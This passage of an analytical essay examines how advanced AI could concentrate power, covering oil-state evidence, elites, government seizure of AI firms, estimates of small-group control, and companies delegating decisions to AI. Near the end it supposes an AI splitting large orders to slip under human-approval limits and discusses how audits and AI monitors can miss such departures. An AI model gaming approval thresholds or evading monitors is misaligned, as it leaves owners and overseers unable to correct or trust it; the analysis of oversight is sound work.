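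Dean Ball, who works on how free societies should adapt to AI, considers these changes together in a September 2026 essay that launched a blog at OpenAI. Giving his own views, Ball argues that if machines could supply the force, administration and revenue, rulers might no longer need a bargain with society as a whole. He warns that people could lose power while still voting for their representatives, and borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written rights that nothing else supports. He proposes balancing powerful groups against each other rather than spreading power as widely as possible. The essay describes a mechanism but does not estimate how likely it is.

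Carvalho makes the most extreme version of the argument. He writes that elites who no longer needed workers would have a reason to undo the reforms of the twentieth century and no reason to support a basic income. They might withdraw into isolated palaces and eventually see no point in other people existing. He presents this as an unlikely extreme, because it depends on elites having almost no sympathy for or shared identity with anyone else, but rich people already give money to strangers who can do nothing for them.

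These dependencies would probably not disappear together. Drago and Laine expect capable robots to arrive later than AGI, so a government might automate its tax office years before its police. Until then, it could fund itself with AI revenue but would still need officers willing to face a crowd. A small number of workers might even gain leverage. If the power grid depended on just 5,000 technicians, a strike by them could stop everything that runs on electricity. But satisfying 5,000 technicians would cost a government much less than satisfying a whole population, and the technicians might bargain only for themselves.

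### What oil states show

A rentier state is a country that lives largely on income from abroad, usually from oil, that few of its people help to produce. Its rulers can collect much less tax than other rulers have to. If this makes them less answerable to the public, it supports the part of the intelligence curse argument about revenue.

Ross tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, with 2,183 yearly observations. He scored each country from 0 to 10 for democracy and estimated an equation of this form:

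democracy now = a + b₁ × oil + b₂ × other minerals + b₃ × log of income per person + b₄ × Muslim share of population + b₅ × OECD membership + b₆ × democracy five years ago + year effects

Oil and other mineral exports are measured as a percentage of GDP, and both these and income are from five years before the democracy score. The estimate for b₁ was −0.0346, so each additional percentage point of GDP from oil exports was associated with a democracy score about 0.035 points lower. For Kuwait or Nigeria, where oil exports were about 45% of GDP, that is a difference of about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect. Exports of food and other farm products did not have this effect, which is what one would expect if the problem is income that takes few workers to produce.

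Many oil states are on the Arabian Peninsula, and countries there may have been undemocratic for reasons other than oil. When Ross allowed for this possibility, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60% but remained statistically significant.

Ross also looked for the reasons behind the pattern. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and goods were more democratic, and accounting for this reduced the effect of oil by 17%. But taxes from two or three years earlier had little effect. Accounting for military spending reduced the oil effect by 6%, though the link between higher military spending and less democracy was only marginally significant. These rough tests give some support to the idea that untaxed people have less influence, but most of the oil effect must come from something else.

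Rich countries appear safer in Ross's results, mainly because the same oil income is a smaller share of their economies. His equation predicts that new oil exports worth $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. If oil grew to the same share of GDP in both countries, the equation would predict the same loss. AI could become a very large share of a rich economy, so the countries that expect to earn the most from it may be less safe than these results suggest.

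A more serious problem is that oil countries may have been different before they found oil. Ross reports in a footnote that oil's effect was not significant when he used a method that compares each country only with itself over time. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built much longer historical records for *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which relies mainly on this kind of comparison. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and many of their estimates suggested that resources had helped democracy.

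Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil became harmful only after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, which governments took over when they nationalised their oil industries. If this is right, data that combine the two periods hide the effect. The danger from AI income would also depend on how much of it reaches the state. Ross's earlier review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), found robust evidence that petroleum keeps authoritarian governments in power longer. This is a narrower claim than that oil turns democracies into dictatorships.

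In Latin America, countries with oil have even been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and their dictatorships were more likely to become democracies, according to Thad Dunning's research as reported in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* Dunning's explanation is that oil money can pay for public services, so rich people have less to fear from voters who want to tax them. In terms of the inequality, oil lowers the cost of conceding. AI profits might not do the same, because the rich people who feared the tax would own the AI.

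Dictators with similar oil wealth have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog think that credible threats of revolt pushed rulers such as Oman's to build welfare states.

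Oman's history fits the inequality well, but it offers little hope to people living under an automated dictatorship. Drago and Laine point out that a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression later. Oil did not help the sultan detect nearly every serious threat, but they point out that AI could help a ruler do so.

Norway is the best-known example of a country that handled oil well. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with an honest bureaucracy, working courts and an active press. Its oil fund was worth more than $300,000 per citizen by early 2025. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

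Many of the countries likely to earn the most from AI look more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea. But Norway's government still had to recruit Norwegians as soldiers, police and officials, and oil was never its only source of income. The evidence from oil states can therefore show what happens when a state needs its people's taxes less, but not what happens when it stops needing people at all.

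### Why people might keep some leverage

Voters do not need to be economically useful to have influence. Pensioners do little paid work and do not serve in the army, yet governments in many democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. As long as elections decided who governed, a party that ignored everyone without a job would lose to one that did not. The example of pensioners is a strong objection to the idea that governments invest in people mainly to get taxes back. It is a weaker answer to the worry that elections would stop mattering, because today's pensioners live in states that still depend on younger workers and soldiers.

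Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how elections could lose their force without anyone cancelling them. If AI progress were very fast, the most important decisions might be made between two elections. Misinformation and lobbying could also make the vote a poorer guide to what people want. Courts could lose their force too. A judge can order a prisoner's release, but somebody has to open the cell. If the locks and guards were automated and answered only to the president, the order might have no effect.

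A government that wanted to ignore elections or courts would still have to overcome resistance from the people who run them, and its success could depend on when government work was automated. While the army and civil service were still mostly human, soldiers and officials could refuse to help, as they can now. Strong institutions might use that time to set rules for the machines that would replace these people, but weak ones might give the president control of the machines before anyone had considered whether to do so.

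Some rulers also want people's approval for its own sake or believe they have a duty to the public. If V is the value a ruler places on a fair settlement for these reasons, the ruler concedes when p × L + V > C. With p × L at only 1.5 after automation and C at 6, V would have to be more than 4.5. A ruler of a very rich state might easily value a settlement that much if people asked only for a comfortable life. People could rely on this less if they asked for power, and a good ruler's successor might put V at zero. Persuasive AI could also let rulers get public approval without earning it.

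Citizens could use AI too. Hadshar suggests that competition could keep powerful models widely available, and that AI could make government more transparent and direct democracy more practical by collecting the views of millions of people. An ordinary person could ask an AI system to search a thousand-page budget for payments to a minister's relatives. A protest movement could organise with the skill that only a large party or trade union has now. In the automated example, the ruler would lose 30 if unrest succeeded and 6 by making a concession, so conceding would be the better choice only if such help raised the chance of success from 5% to more than 20%.

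Whether it could do so depends on who controls the systems that people use. A government could run far more copies of an AI system than a protest movement could, and might be able to order the company that supplies both to report the movement's plans or cut off its access. People who ran capable models on their own computers would be harder to silence, but they would still need electricity, and a government with automated police could seize the computers. Ball wants individuals to have broad control over their AI tools, but he also warns against a world in which any malicious person could easily harm thousands of others. Restrictions that protect the public from such attacks could also leave it with weaker AI than the government has.

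## Which human elites would gain and which would lose?

The people who control AI companies, and the heads of governments that can give those companies orders, would probably gain the most power. Owners of older businesses could become much richer while their share of the economy shrank. Lawyers, managers and officials could lose the jobs that give them influence now. Who gains and who loses depends largely on who owns the new kinds of capital and whether the state can take it from them.

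### Landowners and industrialists

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, compares today's owners of capital to Europe's landed aristocrats. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the main form of capital, and the families who owned it also ran the government. Within a century or two they had lost most of their relative power, in many countries without a revolution, even though they had seemed likely to own the new factories, canals and railways, which all needed large investments. Millidge mainly worries that humanity as a whole could lose power in the same way to AI systems that own property. But today's human owners could also lose power to new human owners, as the aristocrats did.

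Part of his explanation is that landlords knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could set rents that left tenants with little more than a living. They did not know what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so an industrialist who paid an ordinary rent kept the rest. Many industrialists also started with a small loan and one factory and paid for the next one out of profits, which gave aristocrats few chances to buy into the business. The owner of a data centre could be in a similar position today, renting the same chips at the same price to a hundred start-ups without knowing which would soon be worth more than the data centre.

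British history broadly supports the comparison, but the change was slow. Thomas Piketty estimates that farmland made up nearly two-thirds of Britain's national capital in the early eighteenth century and makes up less than 2% today. But the historian W. D. Rubinstein found that more than half of Britain's richest men were landowners until about 1880, a century after the first cotton mills. He also found that the largest new fortunes came more often from banking and trade in London than from factories.

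Much of the landowners' eventual decline came from cheap imported grain and higher taxes, rather than from industrialists outgrowing them. Steamships and railways brought the grain from America, and the British price of wheat fell by more than half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s. Farm rents fell too. Parliament, which by then answered to many more voters, raised the top rate of tax on inherited estates from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919. Landowners did much better if the new economy needed their land. The Grosvenor family owned the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia in London, and still has a fortune of around £10 billion.

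If AI spread as slowly as steam power, today's rich would have generations to adjust. Unlike the aristocrats of that era, they could also own AI systems that did an engineer's work. This would let old families compete with founders on more equal terms, unless the AI companies kept their best systems for themselves.

### How a new sector can overtake an old one

Suppose that today's owners have all of an old sector worth 100, which grows by 5% a year. They also have 30% of a new sector worth 1, which grows by 40% a year, and newcomers own the other 70%. After t years, the old owners' share of everything is

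(100 × 1.05^t + 0.3 × 1.4^t) / (100 × 1.05^t + 1.4^t)

| Years | Old sector | New sector | Old owners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 163 | 29 | 89% |
| 15 | 208 | 156 | 70% |
| 20 | 265 | 837 | 47% |
| 30 | 432 | 24,201 | 31% |

The old owners lose little in the first ten years. The new sector becomes the larger one after about 16 years, and the old owners' overall share then falls towards 30%, their share of the new sector. After 20 years they are still about five times as rich as at the start, so many of them might not feel they had lost anything.

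Millidge argues that the old owners would eventually be diluted even if newcomers captured only a small part of the value of new investment. If newcomers capture 1% of the value in each round of investment, the old owners' share after n rounds is 0.99^n, which falls to a half after 69 rounds. Faster growth would shorten the rounds, so the dilution would happen sooner. But the formula assumes that the old owners never regain what newcomers capture. In practice, founders often sell shares to older investors, and founders' heirs can lose money, so the real decline would be slower and might stop.

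The old owners would avoid the loss if they diversified fully. If they started with 99.3% of each sector, they would still own 99.3% of everything after 20 years, however fast the new sector grew. They would need to swap only about 0.7 units of the old sector for 0.7 units of the new one, which is less than 1% of their wealth.

But the newcomers would have to accept that price. Over 20 years, one unit of the new sector grows to 837 and one unit of the old sector grows to 2.65. A newcomer who knew this would want about 315 units of the old sector for each unit of the new one, and only 100 exist. If everyone knew it, the price of the new sector would jump immediately and the old owners' share would fall to 47%. Diversification therefore protects owners only if they buy before the market, themselves included, foresees the growth.

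The table also shows that owners who diversified fully in year 10 would keep 89% from then on, while those who waited until year 15 would keep 70%, as long as sellers still didn't price in future growth.

For most of their history, OpenAI and Anthropic took money only from selected investors, so almost no one could hold a fully diversified portfolio. A pension fund that tracked the stock market could own a small part of them only indirectly, through companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that had invested in them. Anthropic then listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026 and raised more than $80 billion, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*. Index funds may also be able to buy into new listings sooner, because a new Nasdaq rule lets very large companies join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days instead of three months, according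 to Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*. Funds that track the index then have to buy the shares, at a price that already includes years of growth.

They also get very little control. Anthropic's seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes through a special class of shares, and NDTV puts their fortunes at about $20 billion each. Whitehead reports that SpaceX, which has merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, planned to give Musk and other insiders shares with ten times the usual votes. An old family could therefore preserve its wealth by diversifying while the founders of AI companies gained the power that wealth used to bring.

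### Could a government take the companies?

The founders' votes are legal rights, and a state can change the law. Fernando Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, argues that the owners of AI companies would be almost defenceless once AI could do all work. He describes them as a very thin layer between the state above and the machines below. The machines can run without the owners, and the state can give the machines orders directly. In his wartime scenario, the government demands the owners' factories, and when the owners sue, it arrests them and takes their shares. Generals and members of Congress become the board of the arms manufacturer Raytheon, and the AI that runs the company resumes building missiles.

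Countries that respect property usually do better than countries that confiscate it. Borretti argues that this is true only because people create the wealth, and people stop working hard if they expect the state to take the results. An obedient AI would work just as hard for a new owner, so this incentive to respect property would not protect the AI's current owner.

His reply is weaker for investors than for workers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies earn 10 units each and pay a quarter of it in tax, so the state collects 25. The state then seizes one of them. The company's engineers leave and its earnings fall to 4, while the other nine owners invest less and their companies earn only 8 each. The state now receives 4 + 0.25 × 72 = 22, which is less than before. If AI runs the seized company, its earnings stay at 10 and the state receives 28, even if the other nine still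 earn only 8 each. The state would lose money only if the owners' fear of seizure reduced those companies' earnings by more than a third.

AI would therefore make confiscation more tempting, but owners could still defend themselves by investing abroad or not at all. A state that seized all ten companies would not depend on private owners to invest, but it would have to choose every investment itself. Governments have often chosen investments badly, though AI might make them better at it.

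Borretti also assumes that the AI would obey whoever legally owned the company. But its developers might have trained it to obey them personally, or to refuse certain orders from anyone. A government in a dispute with an AI company might depend on that company for its defence. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects that every country's military will eventually rely completely on AI, because nothing else will protect it from other countries' AI-run militaries. If one company were far ahead, its government might have no good alternative supplier. In June 2026, Cotra estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of each other, which leaves the American government with a choice of suppliers. She thinks the situation is more dangerous if AI systems doing AI research leads to very rapid progress.

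Borretti says he disagrees with other people mainly about politics, because he thinks "the rich just don't have that much political power." By contrast, Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, describes a United States where a handful of billionaires already have enormous political influence, and where low taxes on capital and weak competition law are both a cause and a result of that influence. The two claims are partly compatible, because rich people may be able to win lower taxes in peacetime and still be unable to stop soldiers from entering a data centre.

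The British East India Company had both money and soldiers. It ran courts, collected taxes and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's, according to *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bloomberg column by Gautam Mukunda that appeared in Bulgarian. In the 1770s, nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons held its shares or took payments from it. Britain nationalised the company and took over its land and army after the Indian uprising of 1857, by which time the company had ruled much of India for about a century.

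The American government has recently threatened one AI company while letting the industry regulate itself. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a deadline to accept "all lawful use" of the company's Claude models. Platformer reported that the Pentagon might otherwise use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law meant for directing factories. Mukunda notes that Anthropic kept refusing to let its models power fully autonomous weapons. Its founders held a majority of the votes when it went public that November.

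The White House has also started to decide who may use dangerous AI capabilities. *Government control of AI has begun* (Hashim) criticises this because Congress has set no rules for such decisions. But in September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an agreement that left audits to the companies' own boards. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that no public authority would receive reports or impose penalties. These events fit Borretti's view that the state is stronger, but they show that a government may not want to use its strength.

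When a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would give the technology up to the government, he said that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He preferred some form of joint oversight by democratic governments, according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*.

### How likely is control by a very small group?

In November 2026, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026). The paper estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that developers solve alignment.

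Heads of government account for most of the 23%. In one of the two likeliest routes, an authoritarian state pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI. In the other, a democracy's elected leader forms a partnership with one of the top AI companies. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and would have the means to stop it.

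A partnership would avoid this obstacle. A president could protect a company from courts and competitors, and the company could give the president AI systems that did not depend on the loyalty of officials. The president and the company's leader would both gain at the expense of other elites, including judges, legislators and rival companies. They might turn on each other later, when one no longer needed the other.

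The 23% applies only if both assumptions are true, and either could be wrong. If there is a 50% chance that both are true, there is an 11.5% chance that they are true and this happens. The threshold of 25 people also leaves out less extreme outcomes, such as 500 owners and politicians running the world, even though nearly everyone else would have lost power.

The numbers are mostly intuition. nonplus gives wide ranges and combines overall guesses with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed guesses. Breaking a route into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree, but small differences in the estimate for each step can change the result a lot. For example, a route with four steps has about a 6% chance if each step has a 50% chance, and about 13% if each has 60%. The ranking of governments above companies is better supported than the exact figures, because companies face an obstacle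 that governments do not. Governments are also much larger. Hadshar notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP, while the largest national economy accounts for about a quarter.

### How wealth could become political power

A company could become politically dominant without an army. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that deliberate power grabs, economic dominance and weaker public understanding could reinforce each other. People who had lost their economic importance would find it harder to resist a power grab, and they might not notice one if they relied on misleading AI systems for information. A group that had gained power could use it to become richer and to influence what people believed.

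In Hadshar's example, the organisations with the best AI gain the equivalent of millions of efficient workers, and some become ten or a hundred times more capable. They use this advantage to turn the public against their opponents and make deals with other powerful groups. Inside each organisation, loyal AI systems replace employees until a few people at the top control the whole workforce. Elections continue, but political parties use biased AI systems from large technology companies to help choose their candidates. The candidates compete to offer the most generous payments, and voters are happy because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides on foreign policy and investment.

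Hadshar thinks the public may be a less important check than some smaller groups, such as journalists and judges. If events moved very fast, journalists and judges would have to use AI to keep up with the news or the evidence in a case. A company that supplied the AI could influence their work without bribing or threatening anyone. People might stop using systems that were obviously biased, but slight bias would be harder to detect and to organise against.

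One objection is that almost everyone would lose from such an outcome, including many people who are powerful now. The head of the fourth-ranked AI company, a senator and the owner of a supermarket chain would all have reason to oppose the leading company. Hadshar accepts that this is a strong objection, but says that powerful people already act strategically and that high stakes have not suddenly made them sensible in the past. They would also have to agree on whom to stop. Closer government supervision of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power, but easier for a government.

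AI companies and their owners already spend money on elections. Mukunda reports that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. That is almost $40 for every resident of the district, but less than 0.2% of one Anthropic founder's fortune. National groups have raised more. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger AI safeguards.

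Donors connected to OpenAI, Palantir and Anthropic supported different candidates in New York, so their spending could not have achieved what all of them wanted. This competition protects the public a little, because voters hear opposing arguments and no company can count on every politician. It would protect them less if the companies agreed on a policy, such as low taxes on AI profits. The September agreement with the White House gave the industry a favourable result before the general election, so access to the president may have mattered more than votes in Congress.

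### Lawyers, managers and officials

Most members of today's elites have influence because organisations need their skills, not because they own a large company or run a country. AI could remove the need for those skills. Peter Turchin, who studies why societies become unstable, thinks this group could be the most dangerous for a government to neglect.

Turchin argues that poor and angry people rarely make a revolution by themselves. They need leaders and organisation, which come from "counter-elites", educated and ambitious people who have failed to get the positions they expected. He compares how well different victims of machines could resist. Horses had no way to resist, and their number in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960. Men without degrees, whose wages have stagnated since the late 1970s, could at least vote for politicians who promised to overturn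 the system. People with advanced degrees also have the skills and contacts to organise a movement.

Turchin worries most about law graduates. Robespierre, Lenin, Castro, Lincoln and Gandhi were all lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. Many new lawyers were disappointed even before AI arrived. In 2020, about a quarter of reported starting salaries were near $190,000 and about half were near $60,000, with almost none in between. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. If firms used AI for the tasks they now give to junior lawyers, many graduates who expected the higher salary would get the lower one or leave the profession, often with large debts.

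Fairlie and Wu's unemployment figures show little sign of such a crisis so far, but they would miss law graduates who are bitter about settling for worse jobs. A better reason for doubt is that the number of young people in the age group most associated with unrest peaked in the United States in the late 2010s and is now falling. Turchin accepts this but considers other causes of instability more important. Frustrated graduates would also need a cause that other people supported, and warehouse workers, for example, might not risk much to restore lawyers' salaries.

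Governments could reduce the danger by hiring some of these graduates, even if AI could do the work more cheaply. They could also automate the civil service by not replacing officials who retired. Serving officials would keep their salaries and so have less reason to resist. The people who lost most would be graduates who had never entered government and did not know how it worked. Sudden dismissals would be riskier for a ruler, because former officials would know which systems were essential and which old colleagues might help them.

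Displaced professionals would probably be most influential early in the transition, when AI had taken over their work but the government still relied on human soldiers and police. If they organised a movement that won before machines could keep order, its leaders would take over whatever factories and surveillance systems the old elite had automated, and might keep them.

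## Could owners lose control of companies they still own?

Owners could keep all their shares in a company but lose effective control of it if AI systems made most of its decisions, and made too many too quickly for anyone to follow. How much control they lost would depend on how closely the AI followed their wishes and whether they could tell when it didn't. Critics reply that humans would keep economic power because they would still receive the profits.

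### From tool to manager to boardroom

At the battery company in which one family owns most of the shares, employees at first use AI as a tool, for example to compare suppliers' bids or check a design. At this stage, competition pushes the company to cut costs, because a rival whose buyers handle twice as many bids can sell batteries slightly more cheaply. The family can still change almost anything, because the employees know how to do the work without AI and can usually recognise a bad answer.

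That knowledge could fade before AI takes over the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon make worthless. If the family expects AI to do all the buying in five years, it has little reason to train a new buyer. Five years later, fewer people can do the job, so giving it to AI looks even more sensible.

In the second stage, AI manages the company's daily business. It chooses suppliers, sets prices and schedules the factory, and people review its decisions. Suppose it makes 2,000 decisions a day and a person needs ten minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take about 42 people working eight-hour days. A rival that skips the review saves 42 salaries and can accept a good offer before the family's reviewers have read it. Kulveit and colleagues add that employing people involves social contributions and safety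 rules, which have few equivalents for AI.

Attitudes toward human control could also change. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours that putting a person in charge of anything important would come to look irresponsible, like letting a visiting child perform surgery. An insurer might eventually charge owners more for a factory with human supervisors.

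At this stage, the family can still limit what the AI spends, require human approval for large contracts or switch to another supplier's system. But limits can have side effects. If orders above $100,000 need approval and smaller ones go through immediately, a system rewarded for speed may learn to split large orders into small ones, even if it has no plan to escape supervision.

In the third stage, the board approves proposals it cannot assess. One AI system designs a new plant, another forecasts demand for its batteries, and a third condenses 4,000 pages of analysis into ten for the directors. The directors can reject the plan, but to get an alternative they would have to ask the AI for one or commission a study by human experts, and rivals might finish their own plants before the study was ready. The family can still dismiss the board, sell its shares or close the company, but none of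 these would help it choose a better plant. A new board would depend on the same AI or a similar one.

Duvenaud compares owners in this position to a "useless head of state" in a machine economy they do not understand. He considers the position dangerous because the owners would neither produce nor decide anything, and whoever ran the economy might eventually see no reason to keep paying them.

Competition would push some companies further than others. Suppose the battery company and a less careful rival start at the same size and reinvest all their profits. The rival earns 10% a year on its capital, while the family earns 8% because it pays for human oversight. After 30 years, the family's company would be about 58% as large as the rival, and the family might gladly accept that. In an industry where companies normally earn only 1%, the same oversight would cause a loss every year. The pressure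 that Kulveit and colleagues describe is therefore strongest where profits are low, and weaker for a company with a monopoly or a patient owner.

### How far companies have gone

The most detailed figures on delegation come from the AI company Anthropic, which in September 2026 published an index of how much of its own AI research and development is done by AI. The index runs from 0, where AI has no part in the work, to 5, where AI works with no human involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company's Claude models reached level 4 in 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At level 4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least at level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none was at level 5.

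Anthropic has an interest in how people see these numbers, and nobody outside the company has reproduced them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company itself acknowledges that AI developers have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Outsiders may be able to check more in future, because Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access similar to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

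Supervision is already under strain at Anthropic. *When AI builds itself*, published by the company, reports that its engineers deliver eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Human review has become the slowest part of the process, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company in this position has to hire more reviewers, slow down or review less carefully. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether people can keep up with overseeing AI research as it accelerates. The paper recommends that companies track oversight directly, because tests of what AI can do in principle don't answer that question.

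Most other companies have delegated much less. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June, including about AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Among respondents from organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion a year, 40% said their organisation had moved beyond trials and was expanding its use of agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Agents were most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering.

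In the 2026 survey, only 37% of respondents credited AI with any improvement in their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. This suggests that competition is not yet forcing companies to give up control, since they can safely ignore AI that isn't making their rivals money. Managers have also overestimated the speed of change. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had.

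Two other results fit the argument better. Among the 6% of respondents who reported the largest gains from AI, nearly three-quarters said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned how it works, compared with a quarter of the rest. If companies must reorganise around AI to profit from it, undoing the change will be expensive. And 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI coding tools. Building its own software makes a company less dependent on suppliers, but may leave it running programs that no employee fully understands.

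AI has also reached the boardroom, as an assistant without a vote. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that directors use it to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge managers, often without a formal policy. News Anyway's *The AI CEO* (2026), a less reliable source, found no verifiable case of a Fortune 500 company giving an AI system a formal board vote. The nearest precedent is VITAL, an algorithm that the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures named a board observer in 2014, mostly for publicity.

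Shareholders are supposed to correct a company's board by voting. According to News Anyway, a large American financial institution announced in January 2026 that an internal AI system would guide its votes at company meetings, replacing advice from outside firms. If directors use AI to write their reports and large investors use AI to read them and recommend votes, people on both sides could take part without understanding much of what they exchange.

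The AI chief executives appointed so far give little evidence about whether owners could lose control of their companies. The Chinese games company NetDragon and the Polish drinks company Dictador each appointed one, but The Business Times' *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO?* says both appointments were probably publicity stunts. *Ahmad's Rebrands As Ahmad's HotChicken And Appoints "AI CEO"* reports that NetDragon's had duties such as processing leave requests. That article is about a Malaysian restaurant chain that made a similar appointment but gave few details.

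In a more serious test, a start-up called Skyfall AI plans to buy a company and give an AI real authority to double its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). The business will be small, and the founders are betting $1 million on the attempt, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Is Coming for CEOs' Jobs Next* (2026). Both reports date from July 2026 and describe only a plan.

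Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said he wants it to be the first big company with an AI chief executive. The Business Times reports that he could see himself staying on as its public face, because employees might not accept a machine that could dismiss them. Such a company would look much the same from outside as one Altman ran himself, so shareholders might not notice when the change happened.

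### What an audit would find

Owners already delegate to managers they cannot watch all day, and auditors check samples of the managers' work. Suppose the battery company's AI makes a million decisions a year and 0.1% of them depart from the family's wishes. If an auditor picks 100 decisions at random, the chance that all of them are fine is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. The chance of finding at least one departure is therefore

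1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

This assumes the auditor recognises every departure. If she recognises only half of them, perhaps because the reasons for a decision are hard to follow, the chance falls to 4.9%.

| Decisions checked | Chance of finding a departure if she recognises all | If she recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 99.3% |

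A clean audit of 100 decisions would reassure the family very little. Even if 3% of all decisions were bad, or 30,000 a year, the auditor would still find no bad ones in the sample about 5% of the time.

Regular audits work better against a persistent fault. Checking 100 decisions every week would give the family a more than 99% chance of finding at least one departure within a year. Finding one could also be more useful than catching one dishonest employee, since copies of the same AI system probably share the fault and the company could correct them all at once. Sampling is a poor defence against a single disastrous decision. If one decision in the million would ruin the company, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including it. The family could have people examine every very large contract, but a harmful decision might look small when the AI makes it.

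A second AI system could read all million decisions. Suppose it flags 90% of the 1,000 departures and wrongly flags 1% of the other decisions. Of its 10,890 warnings, 900 would be correct. If the auditor checked 100 of the flagged decisions at random, she would have a better than 99.9% chance of finding at least one real departure, compared with 9.5% before.

This improvement depends on the second system detecting the first one's errors. If both came from the same developer or were trained on similar data, they might make the same mistakes. Suppose the second system flagged only 1% of the real departures, the same rate at which it flags good decisions. Only 10 of its 10,000 warnings, or 0.1%, would be correct, and the auditor would be back to a 9.5% chance.

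The family could test the second system by planting bad decisions and counting how many it caught, but this would cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. The second system also needs complete records, a good understanding of what the family wants and no reason to protect the system it is checking. Using a competitor's AI as the auditor would reduce the risk that both systems have the same fault, but it would also expose the company's secrets to that competitor.

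At Anthropic, AI already does much of the work of checking AI agents. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month. Another system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a human.

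Business Today reports that the second system flags one or two records in every thousand. Human reviewers therefore see roughly one record in every one or two million through this channel. These are the cases the AI rates most urgent, which is much better than a random sample if those ratings are right. The published figures count only what the monitor caught, so the low number of blocked decisions could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses a good deal.

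### Would the profits still belong to people?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks that Kulveit and colleagues have not shown how humans as a whole would lose economic power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, he accepts that people would stop earning wages but argues that some would still own the capital. If AI systems earned no wages either, all income would go to these owners, who could have highly capable AI invest it for them.

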